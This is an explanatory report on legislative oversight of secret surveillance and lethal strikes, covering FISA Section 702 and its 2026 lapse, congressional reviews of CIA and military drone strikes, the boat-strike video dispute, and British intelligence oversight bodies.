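From the first month, the White House briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees and, later, a few party leaders. They could not bring aides, consult a lawyer or tell their colleagues. In July 2003 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the Senate committee's vice chair, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, since he could not give the letter to a typist. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He kept a sealed copy. The letter shows how little notifying a legislator can accomplish, since its only practical effect was to prove later that he had been uneasy.

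In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify that the programme was legal, and the White House called in the Gang of Eight. Alberto Gonzales, then Bush's counsel, later testified that the legislators had agreed that the programme should continue, but several of them denied this.

The White House was probably not entitled to tell so few people, because the Gang of Eight exception covers only covert action and this was intelligence collection. Defenders could say that the full committees would have leaked, or that no briefed member demanded an end to the programme. The latter argument is weaker than it sounds, because a briefed member could not have asked colleagues for their votes.

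The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request. Congress responded with a temporary law in August 2007, twenty months after the disclosure, and a lasting one in July 2008, thirty-one months after it.

The 2008 law mostly legalized what the president had been doing and gave the companies that had helped him immunity from lawsuits. Its central provision, Section 702, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. A reasonable argument for it was that the 1978 Act could require a warrant for a conversation between two foreigners overseas, because much of the world's traffic by then passed through equipment in the United States.

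The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how the provision works. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification describing how agencies will choose targets, limit the handling of Americans' information and search what they collect. The court checks these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then pick the targets themselves, without the judge's review of each target that the 1978 Act required.

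When Americans write to a foreign target, agencies collect their messages too and can later search the collection for those Americans by name. Most disputes since 2008 have been about these searches.

People who suspected that the NSA was reading their messages had little success in court. *The Nation* magazine and others challenged the 2008 law, but the Supreme Court rejected their case early in 2013. The government had argued that they lacked standing, the legal right to sue, as the magazine recounts in *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping*. They could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages because the evidence was secret.

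### Snowden and the 2015 reform

By 2013 a court had approved the bulk collection of phone records under a secret interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after the 2001 attacks. The section allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to an investigation. The court had accepted that nearly every American's phone records were relevant, because the NSA might need to search them all to find a few useful ones. The intelligence committees knew about this interpretation. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had interpreted the law, but he could not publicly explain why.

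At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false. His office had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and afterwards offered him a chance to correct his answer, but Clapper did not change it.

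On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required a branch of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied thousands of classified files. In March, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. He first called this reply the "least untruthful" one he could give, then apologised for it as erroneous. He kept his job until the end of the Obama administration.

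Senator Wyden had a clearance, knew the right answer and had a witness under questioning, but he still failed to inform the public. He could have disclosed the truth on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say. He would probably have lost his seat on the committee, and with it his access to further secrets.

In July 2013 the House came within twelve votes of cutting off funding for the phone records programme. In June 2015 the USA Freedom Act ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to get those linked to a specific person, account or device. The Act also allowed the court to hear from independent lawyers in important cases. In response to the secret interpretation of Section 215, it required the executive to review the court's significant opinions and release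 what it safely could. The Act left Section 702, the legal basis for the surveillance in many of Snowden's other disclosures, almost unchanged.

An expiry date helped the reform pass. Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015 because the Senate missed the deadline to renew it. The last court order for bulk collection ran out the same day, and the NSA shut the programme down that weekend. Senators who wanted to keep the old law unchanged no longer had a law in force to extend, and the reform passed two days later.

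### A law expires and the collection goes on

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date too, and set a new one at every renewal. It has generally made its changes to the law at these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. But Congress has often postponed the deadlines. In December 2023 it did so by four months, through a provision on page 2,353 of the annual defence bill, as the reporter Singh noted.

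Congress used the April 2024 renewal of Section 702 to make the FBI's internal approval rules for searches on Americans binding. A proposal to require a warrant for these searches had failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. The FBI counted 119,383 searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the community news site anoni.net. It is hard to tell how much of the fall the law caused, because the FBI had adopted the rules before Congress did. The courts may yet settle the warrant question. In February 2025 a federal judge became the first to hold that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for these searches, and the case is before an appeals court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

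The next expiry date was 20 April 2026. On 17 March the surveillance court approved another year of collection but found violations in a classified opinion. *Senators Say the Trump Administration Is Illegally Hiding a FISA Court Ruling* (2026), a report on the site VPNLab that relays *WIRED*, attributes the problem to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records the law requires. If that is right, the FBI's falling totals deserve some caution, since searches that leave no record are hard to count.

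Wyden wanted the opinion published before anyone voted. At the end of April, Congress passed a 45-day extension. The Intercept (2026) reported that in return for Wyden not holding it up, the Senate committee's chair, Tom Cotton, and its vice chair, Mark Warner, would ask the executive to release the opinion within fifteen days. They asked for it by 15 May, but the administration did not comply. On 3 June Wyden (2026) told his colleagues that he had written a classified letter describing the court's findings, which they could read in the Senate's secure rooms. He had been in much the same position in 2011. In March 2026 he had also warned of separate "secret law" on Section 702, in a speech that the security technologist Schneier (2026) urged readers to take seriously in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*.

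Section 702 expired on 12 June for reasons other than the fight over privacy. Early that month, a three-year renewal with modest reforms and no warrant rule had seemed within reach. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* reported that Democrats who had backed Section 702 for years said they would not renew it while Pulte was in line to run the agencies. Seven Republican senators had meanwhile voted to block debate on the renewal deal (Bullis 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). Trump also demanded that any extension be paired with an election bill. On 11 June the House rejected an extension by 198 votes to 218 (Miller 2026, *Congress Fails to Renew FISA Section 702, Creating Surveillance Uncertainty*).

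Collection has continued under a transition clause in the 2008 law, which keeps any existing order or directive in force until its own expiry date. The court's approval in March therefore keeps the programme going until 17 March 2027. The court still supervises it, the old rules remain in force, and companies must still hand over data. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant rule, cites a precedent in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). When the temporary 2007 law lapsed in early 2008, Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under it, and the court ordered the company to comply. A company that refuses now risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day.

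But Charles Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, said continued collection was "not a certainty" and predicted high-stakes litigation, according to News From The States. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk," but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid. Their caution was reasonable in June, but the programme was still running nearly six months later.

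### The fight over renewal

The executive must by law review significant court opinions for release, and it had 180 days to do so for the March opinion. The deadline passed in mid-September with nothing published. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then gave the administration until 6 November to explain the delay and name the officials responsible. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, published on the legal site Just Security, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The release rule, one of the main gains of 2015, has turned out to depend on the goodwill of the officials the opinion criticises.

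In November's elections the Democrats won both chambers, and the timing of a renewal became the main issue. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law. Supporters have a serious case, since Section 702 contributes to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to the *One-Page Fact Sheet* (HPSCI Minority, 2026) from the Democrats on the House intelligence committee. Their leader, Jim Himes, wants to renew it before the new Congress meets in January, even though he is in line to chair the committee then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes him as expecting that a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702." Wyden expects the same and is content to wait. He said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's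 Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, disclosed the plan to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. The defence bill is also not entirely certain to pass this year. The House passed it by only 216 votes to 212, and its rules for the debate required the text sent to the Senate to include a disputed bill on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. House and Senate negotiators had not decided by 18 November whether to include Section 702, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described the question as open on 4 December.

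### What an expiry date can force

An expiry date forces the executive to ask Congress for renewal. Without one, supporters of Section 702 could have blocked every reform since 2008, and the FBI's search rules would probably still be internal policy. In 2015 the deadline carried a real threat because the court order and the statute expired together. In 2026 the court renewed its approval thirty-four days before the statute was due to expire, so the deadline put almost nothing at risk during the first eleven months after it.

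The transition clause sensibly keeps a terrorism investigation from losing surveillance because the Senate adjourned before renewing the law. It also removed the main scare argument for passing a renewal unread. Demand Progress, a campaign group, made that point in April when it said the deadline was real for the statute but not for the programme. But reformers lose leverage too, because the executive has little reason to offer concessions to save the law if nothing happens when it lapses.

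The prospect of a lapse can also lead legislators to invite the president to act alone. On 6 June, six days before the expiry, Cotton and Grassley, the chairs of the two Senate committees most responsible for the surveillance law, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the Congressional Research Service, they urged him to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary," draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would rest on presidential authority, as the programme of 2001 did, and Congress would again have to bring the collection under statute.

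The binding deadline is 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target it sought through American companies, and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. It had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. Many of them would not meet that standard, and the court could not hear so many applications anyway. If Congress has not renewed the law by January, the executive will for once need the votes more than the reformers do, and will have about ten weeks to bargain with a majority that wants changes.

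## How did Congress come to oversee armed drones?

When armed drones appeared in 2001, Congress already had its system of findings, notices and intelligence committees. Even so, congressional staff did not begin regularly inspecting strikes until more than eight years after the first one, and Congress took more than twelve years to require notice of the military's strikes.

### Two agencies, two sets of rules

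On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, an American crew fired a missile from a Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, in combat for the first time. On 3 November 2002 a CIA Predator destroyed a car in Yemen, where the United States was not at war. The missile killed six men, including an al-Qaeda leader and an American citizen. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, praised the operation on television two days later. The public therefore knew about drone strikes almost from the start, although the government treated the CIA's programme as an official secret for about another decade.

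The strike in Afghanistan was part of a war Congress had authorised, while the strike in Yemen was covert action. The CIA needed a presidential finding for covert strikes and had to tell the intelligence committees about them. Military strikes fell under Title 10 and were exempt from the covert action rules as traditional military activities. Until December 2013, no statute specifically required the Pentagon to notify Congress of each military strike.

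The president sent Congress a letter every six months under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into combat. *Targeted Killings and Congressional Oversight*, Zenko's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, shows that these letters disclosed little. In December 2011 the White House wrote vaguely of "additional measures" against al-Qaeda. In June 2012 it acknowledged military "direct action" in Yemen but did not mention drones or the CIA.

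### The monthly reviews

At first the intelligence committees received notices and did little with them. In the Los Angeles Times article *Congress zooms in on drone killings*, a former senior CIA official who left in 2009 said the committees "didn't do any oversight on drone strikes to speak of." No aides came to watch video of the strikes, even after President Bush greatly expanded them in Pakistan in the summer of 2008.

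Dianne Feinstein, who became chair of the Senate intelligence committee in 2009, wanted to know whether drone strikes were as precise as the CIA claimed. Monthly reviews of the strikes began in January 2010, according to Woods (2013), a report for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom. That year the CIA was attacking targets in Pakistan more than twice a week.

About once a month, aides from both intelligence committees drove to CIA headquarters in Virginia, where they sat in a secure room and watched recordings of the latest strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. They read the intelligence that the CIA had used to justify each strike. Sometimes they also saw intercepted phone calls and the agency's assessment of who had died. Legislators occasionally watched the videos, but a small group of aides did most of the reviewing. Feinstein counted 28 of these meetings by May 2012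 and 35 by February 2013, so they were not quite monthly over that period.

This was "police patrol" oversight, which McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to avoid. Feinstein said the review covered every part of the programme. Outside the CIA, only President Obama and his top aides had similar access. Adam Schiff, a Democrat on the House committee, said Americans would feel comfortable with the process if they could sit in the room.

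There is less evidence that the reviews changed anything. Congressional officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had made the CIA more careful, but struggled to name a change the agency had made. "I don't know that we've ever seen anything that we thought was inappropriate," one senior aide said. The CIA may have made no serious mistakes in more than two years of frequent strikes, or the aides may have been unable to spot them.

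### What the reviewers could miss

The reviewers depended on the CIA for the video, the intelligence and the description of what the video showed. One senior aide said he was not an imagery analyst and could judge only whether the CIA's account roughly matched what his "untrained eyes" saw. A senior adviser to the House committee had spent seven years at the Defense Intelligence Agency, but two of the top Republican aides on the Senate side had spent most of their careers on the agriculture committee.

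A strike in Pakistan on 4 June 2012 killed Abu Yahya al-Libi, al-Qaeda's second-in-command. Local officials told reporters that 15 people had died, but congressional aides said that video of the strike showed al-Libi dying alone. The aides offered this as proof that press reports exaggerated casualties.

Ross (2013), also writing for the Bureau, contrasted that account with the findings of a field researcher and several news organisations. They described a series of attacks that killed between 14 and 18 people. By their account, drones returned after the first strike and hit people trying to rescue the wounded, and the last missile killed al-Libi. Both accounts could be true if the aides saw only the end of the footage. The CIA said it gave the committees accurate information and called any accusation to the contrary baseless. The committees refused to comment.

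The case isn't proven, because the accounts of witnesses in a remote region conflict with anonymous descriptions of a secret video. A recording of the whole day would probably have settled it, but aides who believed they had seen everything would have had no reason to ask for more.

The committees could also have talked to people outside the government. In February 2013 Feinstein said that civilian deaths from covert strikes had typically been in the "single digits" each year, and that her committee had done its "utmost to confirm" the executive's figures. The Bureau estimated that the CIA had killed at least 411 civilians in Pakistan since 2004, while single-digit deaths each year would have totaled at most 81 over those nine years.

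The Bureau's count could be wrong. But Woods also found that neither committee had contacted any of the groups that had investigated strikes on the ground. These included the Associated Press, which had interviewed more than 80 civilian eyewitnesses, and a team from New York and Stanford universities. This criticism of the reviews is stronger because it holds whichever casualty figure is right. A committee that compares a CIA video with a CIA summary can catch inconsistencies, but it will miss any error that appears in both.

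The overseers also could not easily act on what they saw. Feinstein told the newspaper *The Hill* that when overseers saw something wrong and asked to address it, they were "told no" because the strikes were covert.

Legislators on other committees knew even less. At a June 2012 hearing, the House Judiciary Committee revealed that the White House had not shown it the legal memo on killing American citizens or briefed it on the memo. Zenko called it "indefensible" to claim that closed sessions of the intelligence committees were enough, and urged the armed services and foreign relations committees to hold hearings. Also that June, 26 legislators wrote to Obama about signature strikes, in which the United States attacked armed men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, often without knowing who they were. One signatory, Hank Johnson, sat on the House Armed Services Committee, which oversaw some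 of the military's drone attacks.

### The fight over the legal memos

The committees also lacked the government's legal reasoning. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, had written secret opinions on targeted killing. The opinions became more controversial after a September 2011 strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical cleric and American citizen. Between 2010 and 2013, Feinstein wrote three letters asking for them.

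The administration made concessions when it needed the Senate's votes. In January 2013 Obama nominated John Brennan, his counterterrorism adviser, to lead the CIA, and legislators threatened to hold up the nomination. In the week of Brennan's hearing, the White House let the intelligence committees read two opinions on killing American citizens. The NPR reporter Carrie Johnson recounted in *Sen. Feinstein Says Intelligence Committee Reviews Drone Attacks* that Feinstein wanted seven more. At the hearing, Senator Barbara Mikulski, who had been on the committee for more than ten years, complained that she had been "jerked around by every CIA Director" except one.

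On 5 March the White House agreed to show the Senate committee all its opinions on targeting Americans, and the committee approved Brennan the same day. Senator Rand Paul then held the Senate floor for almost thirteen hours, demanding to know whether a president could use a drone to kill an American citizen on American soil. The attorney general replied that the president could not do so if the citizen was not engaged in combat. The Senate confirmed Brennan on 7 March.

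Senators used the same method in 2014, when Obama nominated David Barron as a judge. Barron had written the main opinion on Awlaki, and the administration let every senator read it before the vote. Senators had now used nominations to get documents that Feinstein's three letters had failed to get, though they had to wait for a suitable nomination. In exchange for their votes, they received only documents and no new limits on the strikes.

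### A notice for the armed services committees

Congress addressed the military's strikes in December 2013, when that year's defence authorisation act required the defence secretary to send written notice of "sensitive military operations" to the armed services and appropriations committees. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, had pushed for the rule. At first, the secretary only had to send the notice "promptly." Congress added a 48-hour limit three years later, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

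| Date | What the law required or changed |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Prompt written notice after a lethal or capture operation outside the United States and outside a theatre of major hostilities |
| December 2016 | Notice within 48 hours of the operation, and 14 days' warning before the Pentagon changes its notification procedures |
| August 2018 | Lethal and capture operations count if they target specific individuals; operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq do not count |
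| December 2021 | Operations in those three countries count again, as do missions to free captives |

The rule also requires periodic briefings on the people and equipment assigned to such operations, but it does not entitle anyone to watch the video or read the intelligence behind a strike. Aides to the intelligence committees had already been doing both for almost four years, though no statute required it.

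By this measure, the deployment lag was just over twelve years, from October 2001 to December 2013. The disclosure lag was about eleven years, counting from the exposure of the Yemen strike. A lag of zero would be legally correct for the CIA, because the covert action rules applied to it from the start. But it would make Congress look much more attentive than it was, because for eight years nobody followed up on the notices those rules produced.

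### Fewer strikes under review

In May 2013 Obama said he wanted the military, rather than a secret intelligence agency, to be the main user of lethal force against terrorists. Dilanian and Regan (2015), in *With less oversight, activists fear more civilian casualties from drone strikes*, found that this shift had reduced Congress's scrutiny of the strikes, although it should have made them more open.

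By late 2015 the CIA was carrying out only about one strike a month. Military special operations forces were using drones to kill a senior militant every two days in Iraq and Syria, where the 2013 notice rule did not apply. Congressional aides did not watch videos of those strikes or examine them one by one. Officials said there were too many strikes, and that the people in charge were overseas or too busy for frequent briefings. The armed services committees also traditionally deferred to the forces they oversaw.

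The Pentagon argued that a drone was just another weapon, like a B-2 bomber, and deserved no special scrutiny. American forces had carried out some 9,000 strikes in that air campaign, too many for any committee staff to review. Thornberry, by then chair of the House committee, said the Pentagon had never resisted when members wanted to investigate further. Senator Angus King, who sat on both the intelligence and armed services committees, thought the two kinds of oversight were "not that different."

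The number of strikes was a good reason not to review every bomb. It was a weaker reason not to review attempts to kill particular people, which were far fewer and depended on secret intelligence about who those people were. Committees could also have examined a sample. Thornberry's reassurance depended on members knowing which strikes to ask about, and in this campaign they usually had to wait for someone to allege that civilians had died.

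The public's main gain came from President Obama, who in July 2016 ordered the director of national intelligence to publish a yearly count of strikes outside areas of active hostilities, with estimates of the combatants and civilians killed. The order covered the CIA as well as the military. The first figures, for 2009 to 2015, listed 473 strikes and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths. Outside groups had estimated far more civilian deaths, but critics now had an official figure to challenge.

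President Trump revoked that reporting requirement in March 2019, and his administration called it superfluous. That was partly true, because in 2017 Congress had required the Pentagon to report every year on civilian casualties from its operations. But that law did not cover the CIA, whose strikes were the most secret, so the public lost the agency's figures. Trump could end the CIA's reporting duty on his own, while the Pentagon's remained because it was in a statute.

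### The boats

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was smuggling drugs. The first strike killed nine of the eleven people aboard. The other two clung to the wreckage until a second strike killed them. That day Trump posted a 29-second video that did not show the survivors.

The attack was the first in a long campaign against boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The military has used crewed aircraft as well as drones, but the campaign borrows heavily from the drone strikes of the previous two decades. *Hegseth tells congressional leaders he is weighing release of boat strike video* (Groves and Mascaro, 2025) reports that officials say they are applying the rules of the global war on terror to drug smugglers.

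The administration also cited its use of drones to justify continuing the strikes without Congress's approval. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* described how the administration planned to continue past that deadline in early November 2025. The administration argued that the strikes were not "hostilities" because drones launched from distant ships carried out most of them and the boats' crews could not endanger Americans. The Obama administration made a similar argument about its air campaign in Libya in 2011. If the argument is right, a president who fights remotely may never need Congress's approval.

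The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Republican chair Roger Wicker and senior Democrat Jack Reed, were already unhappy. On 31 October they published two letters they had sent earlier to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking for the orders for the strikes, the legal rationale and the lists of designated terrorist groups, according to Roll Call's *SASC leaders press DOD for legal justification of boat strikes* (2025). According to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, they wrote that the Pentagon had missed legal deadlines for handing over some of the material.

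The Pentagon had been notifying and briefing the committees throughout. But Reed complained in *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump's Boat Strike Campaign* that for months its briefings omitted the two survivors. The committee learned what had happened to them from press reports, after the *Washington Post* published the story on 28 November. Twelve years after Congress passed the notice law, its armed services committees still learned the most important fact about a strike from a leak.

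Both committees opened inquiries within days, and on 4 December a handful of senior members watched the full video and gave opposite accounts of it. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said he saw two men trying to flip over a boat loaded with drugs "so they could stay in the fight," according to WKBW's *What did lawmakers learn in their private briefing about strikes*. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described two people in distress with a wrecked boat they had no means of moving. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on House Armed Services, said the two were unarmed, had no communications device, and had only the capsized bow of the boat left.

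The briefing settled some facts. Cotton said that US forces had hit the boat four times in all. He and Himes both said that Admiral Frank Bradley, the commander who ordered the second strike, denied receiving an order to "kill them all." Bradley told members that he ordered the second strike so that a cartel could not recover the cocaine. Legislators also learned that the boat had been heading south, towards another vessel bound for Suriname.

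The drone reviews had raised the problem of incomplete recordings, but here the members saw the full recording and still disagreed. Himes told an interviewer that the six or seven members who saw it had divided "precisely on party lines," and CT Mirror (2025) reported that he wanted the public to judge for itself. A video can show where two men were and what they did, but members still had to decide whether the men were shipwrecked, and therefore protected by the laws of war, or still taking part in an attack on the United States, as Cotton believed.

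### Who got to see the video

Congress then tried to use its power over money. In December the House voted 312 to 112 for the annual defence bill, which withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon turned over the orders and unedited video of the strikes (Daily Herald). The bill became law that month. The penalty was tiny relative to the Pentagon's budget and did not affect the campaign itself.

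On 12 December, four Democratic leaders who had seen the recording asked Hegseth to show it to every member of Congress and to speed up its public release (Schumer, Jeffries and colleagues, 2025). Four days later, Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the whole House and Senate without showing it. Hegseth said the public would not see the full version, which was top secret. On 17 December, he allowed members of the two armed services committees, roughly eighty of Congress's 535 members, to watch it with Bradley.

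Democrats who attended said Bradley had told them that the Pentagon could release an edited version without exposing secrets. A military spokeswoman disputed this, saying that releasing the video as members had seen it would put sources and methods at risk (Flaherty, 2025, *Adm. Bradley tells lawmakers it's possible to release part of video*). The need for some editing is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the public could see none of the second strike when Trump and Hegseth had already posted clips of about two dozen other strikes.

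The inquiries ended almost as soon as the committees had seen the evidence. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of House Armed Services, had already told reporters, "It's done." On 18 December Wicker said he was satisfied and had seen "no evidence of war crimes," according to NOTUS's *Senate Armed Services Chair Says 'No Evidence of War Crimes'*. Reed was "entirely dissatisfied" and said the Pentagon still owed the committee records, including the orders, unedited video of all the strikes and the recorded communications from 2 September.

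In June 2026 William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an amendment to the next defence bill to make the Pentagon publish an unclassified version of the video. The House Armed Services Committee rejected it by 27 votes to 29, according to Donnelly's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*.

In May, the Pentagon's inspector general opened a review of the military's boat strikes in Latin America without a request from Congress. The office will check whether the military followed its standard six-phase process for choosing and attacking targets, but not whether the strikes were legal (Finley (2026), in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America*).

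Journalists and campaigners went to court. The *New York Times* sued for the full videos of three strikes, including the first, and in June the Pentagon told a federal judge that it had been right to withhold them (Lotshaw (2026), in *Feds Say NYT Boat Strike Video Request Risks Security Harm*). The American Civil Liberties Union had more success suing for the legal memo justifying the campaign. A court rejected most of the government's reasons for keeping the memo secret, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

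The strikes have continued. They had killed 99 people by the day Wicker declared himself satisfied, and at least 249 by 1 December 2026 (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). About three-fifths of the dead were killed after both Republican chairs had finished asking questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had wanted the Senate committee to subpoena all the video, orders and documents. Democrats will control both armed services committees from January and will be able to issue that subpoena.

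## Did other parliaments take a different path?

In Congress, the party that opposes the president can win a chamber, take over its committees and demand documents. That rarely happens in Britain, Germany or Canada, because whoever can command a majority in the lower house forms the government. Oversight should therefore be weaker there, and in Britain it mostly is. Germany is a partial exception. Judges and coalition partners repeatedly forced the government to accept limits, and the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, voted on armed drones before the armed forces had any.

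### A satellite kept from Parliament

The British signals intelligence agency now called GCHQ began work in 1919. The government did not publicly admit what the agency did until 1983, after one of its linguists had gone to prison for spying for the Soviet Union. Ministers approved phone taps by signing warrants, but no Act of Parliament set out when they could do so.

In 1985 BBC Scotland commissioned the journalist Duncan Campbell to make a television series, *Secret Society*. One episode was to reveal Zircon, a spy satellite that GCHQ wanted so it could depend less on the American NSA. In *Global spy system ECHELON confirmed at last* (The Register, 2015), Campbell put Zircon's price at $700 million and wrote that GCHQ had evaded legislators to get it approved. After an earlier row over a secret upgrade to Britain's nuclear missiles, the government had promised to tell the Public Accounts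 Committee, which checks government spending, about major defence projects. Campbell's archive, *Secret Society and Zircon*, includes his charge that ministers had "flagrantly breached a solemn promise."

Campbell interviewed the committee's chairman for the programme, and word of his questions reached the government. A minister told Parliament that GCHQ had begun looking into the BBC's plans in the summer of 1986 (Hansard, 1987). A University of Warwick summary says GCHQ's director pressed the head of the BBC to shelve the episode, who did so. Campbell published the story in the *New Statesman* in January 1987. Police raided the magazine and BBC Scotland, and Campbell showed the film privately near Parliament.

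Congress set up permanent committees within three years of learning about the CIA's domestic spying, but Parliament set up nothing after Zircon. The Conservatives had a large majority and won another election that June, so their MPs had little reason to investigate their own ministers. Ministers later cancelled the satellite because of its cost.

### Judges in Strasbourg

A lawsuit by James Malone, an antiques dealer, helped shape British interception law. While on trial for handling stolen goods, Malone learned in court that police had tapped his phone. He sued, and in 1979 an English judge found that the tap broke no law but said the subject cried out for legislation. Malone then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. In August 1984 the court ruled that English law did not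 make clear enough when the authorities could intercept communications.

Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act less than a year later, about sixty-six years after GCHQ's predecessor began work. The Act made unauthorised interception a crime, appointed a senior judge to review ministers' warrants and created a tribunal to hear complaints. The tribunal had upheld no complaints by the time another tribunal replaced it in 2000.

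A second Strasbourg case concerned MI5, the domestic security service. Two civil liberties campaigners, Patricia Hewitt and Harriet Harman, complained after a former MI5 officer revealed that the service had kept files on them. Parliament gave MI5 its first governing statute in 1989, while the case was pending.

The Strasbourg cases led to legislation sooner than Zircon did, but the Convention requires only clear rules and some independent remedy. That remedy need not be a parliamentary committee, and the government met the requirement with judges and tribunals. Legislators got a committee only in 1994, when the government also put GCHQ and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, under statute.

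### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses. Under the 1994 law the prime minister chose them, after consulting the leader of the opposition, and received their reports. The committee could examine the agencies' spending, administration and policy, but had no right to investigate operations.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 made Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee a committee of Parliament. The Act gave it the right to require information, which only a minister could refuse to provide, and let it examine past operations of significant national interest. The prime minister still nominates the members, but the two houses appoint them and the members elect their own chair.

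The courts also influenced this reform. In 2010 English judges published a summary of American intelligence about the mistreatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The publication alarmed the government and its allies. Ministers wanted secret hearings for such cases and included them in the same bill as the committee's new powers. The committee had welcomed both proposals when the government made them in 2011, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Statements*.

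Because the committee's members elect its chair, the government could not impose its choice in July 2020. Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, voted for himself and won with opposition votes. Johnson expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party for several months but could not remove him as chair. The prime minister still controls when a report comes out, because the committee cannot publish it until he or she has checked it for damaging secrets. This check delayed a report on Russian influence until after the December 2019 election, and the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee* says the delay seemed to be about the report's conclusions rather than national security.

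The committee has also been easier on the agencies than judges have. In July 2013, weeks after the Snowden disclosures, it cleared GCHQ of using American data to get round British law. In February 2015 the tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies ruled that the arrangements for receiving this data had breached human rights law until late 2014, because the safeguards were secret. The committee then called for a new surveillance law, which Parliament passed in 2016. A judge must now approve the minister's warrant for the most intrusive powers.

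### One drone strike

On 21 August 2015, a Royal Air Force drone strike near Raqqa, Syria, killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State, and two other men, one of them also British. The House of Commons had voted against military action in Syria in 2013, and in 2014 had approved strikes on Islamic State only in Iraq. Britain had never before used a drone to kill a terrorist outside a military campaign it had joined. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament about the strike seventeen days later.

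The Intelligence and Security Committee's *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017) describes how little the committee could then examine. The strike was part of a continuing operation, so the committee needed Cameron's permission to investigate, and he set the terms. It could consider the threat Khan posed, using an oral briefing and written assessments from the time. Cameron did not let it examine two American strikes that had killed other British members of Islamic State, because the United States had decided to carry them out.

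The committee received two MI5 assessments and 25 of the intelligence reports behind them. It also asked how the military chose targets and weighed the risk to bystanders, but officials said this lay outside the inquiry's scope. They gave the same reason for withholding the papers that civil servants had put to ministers, including the "central document," a submission dated 1 April 2015 to the foreign secretary.

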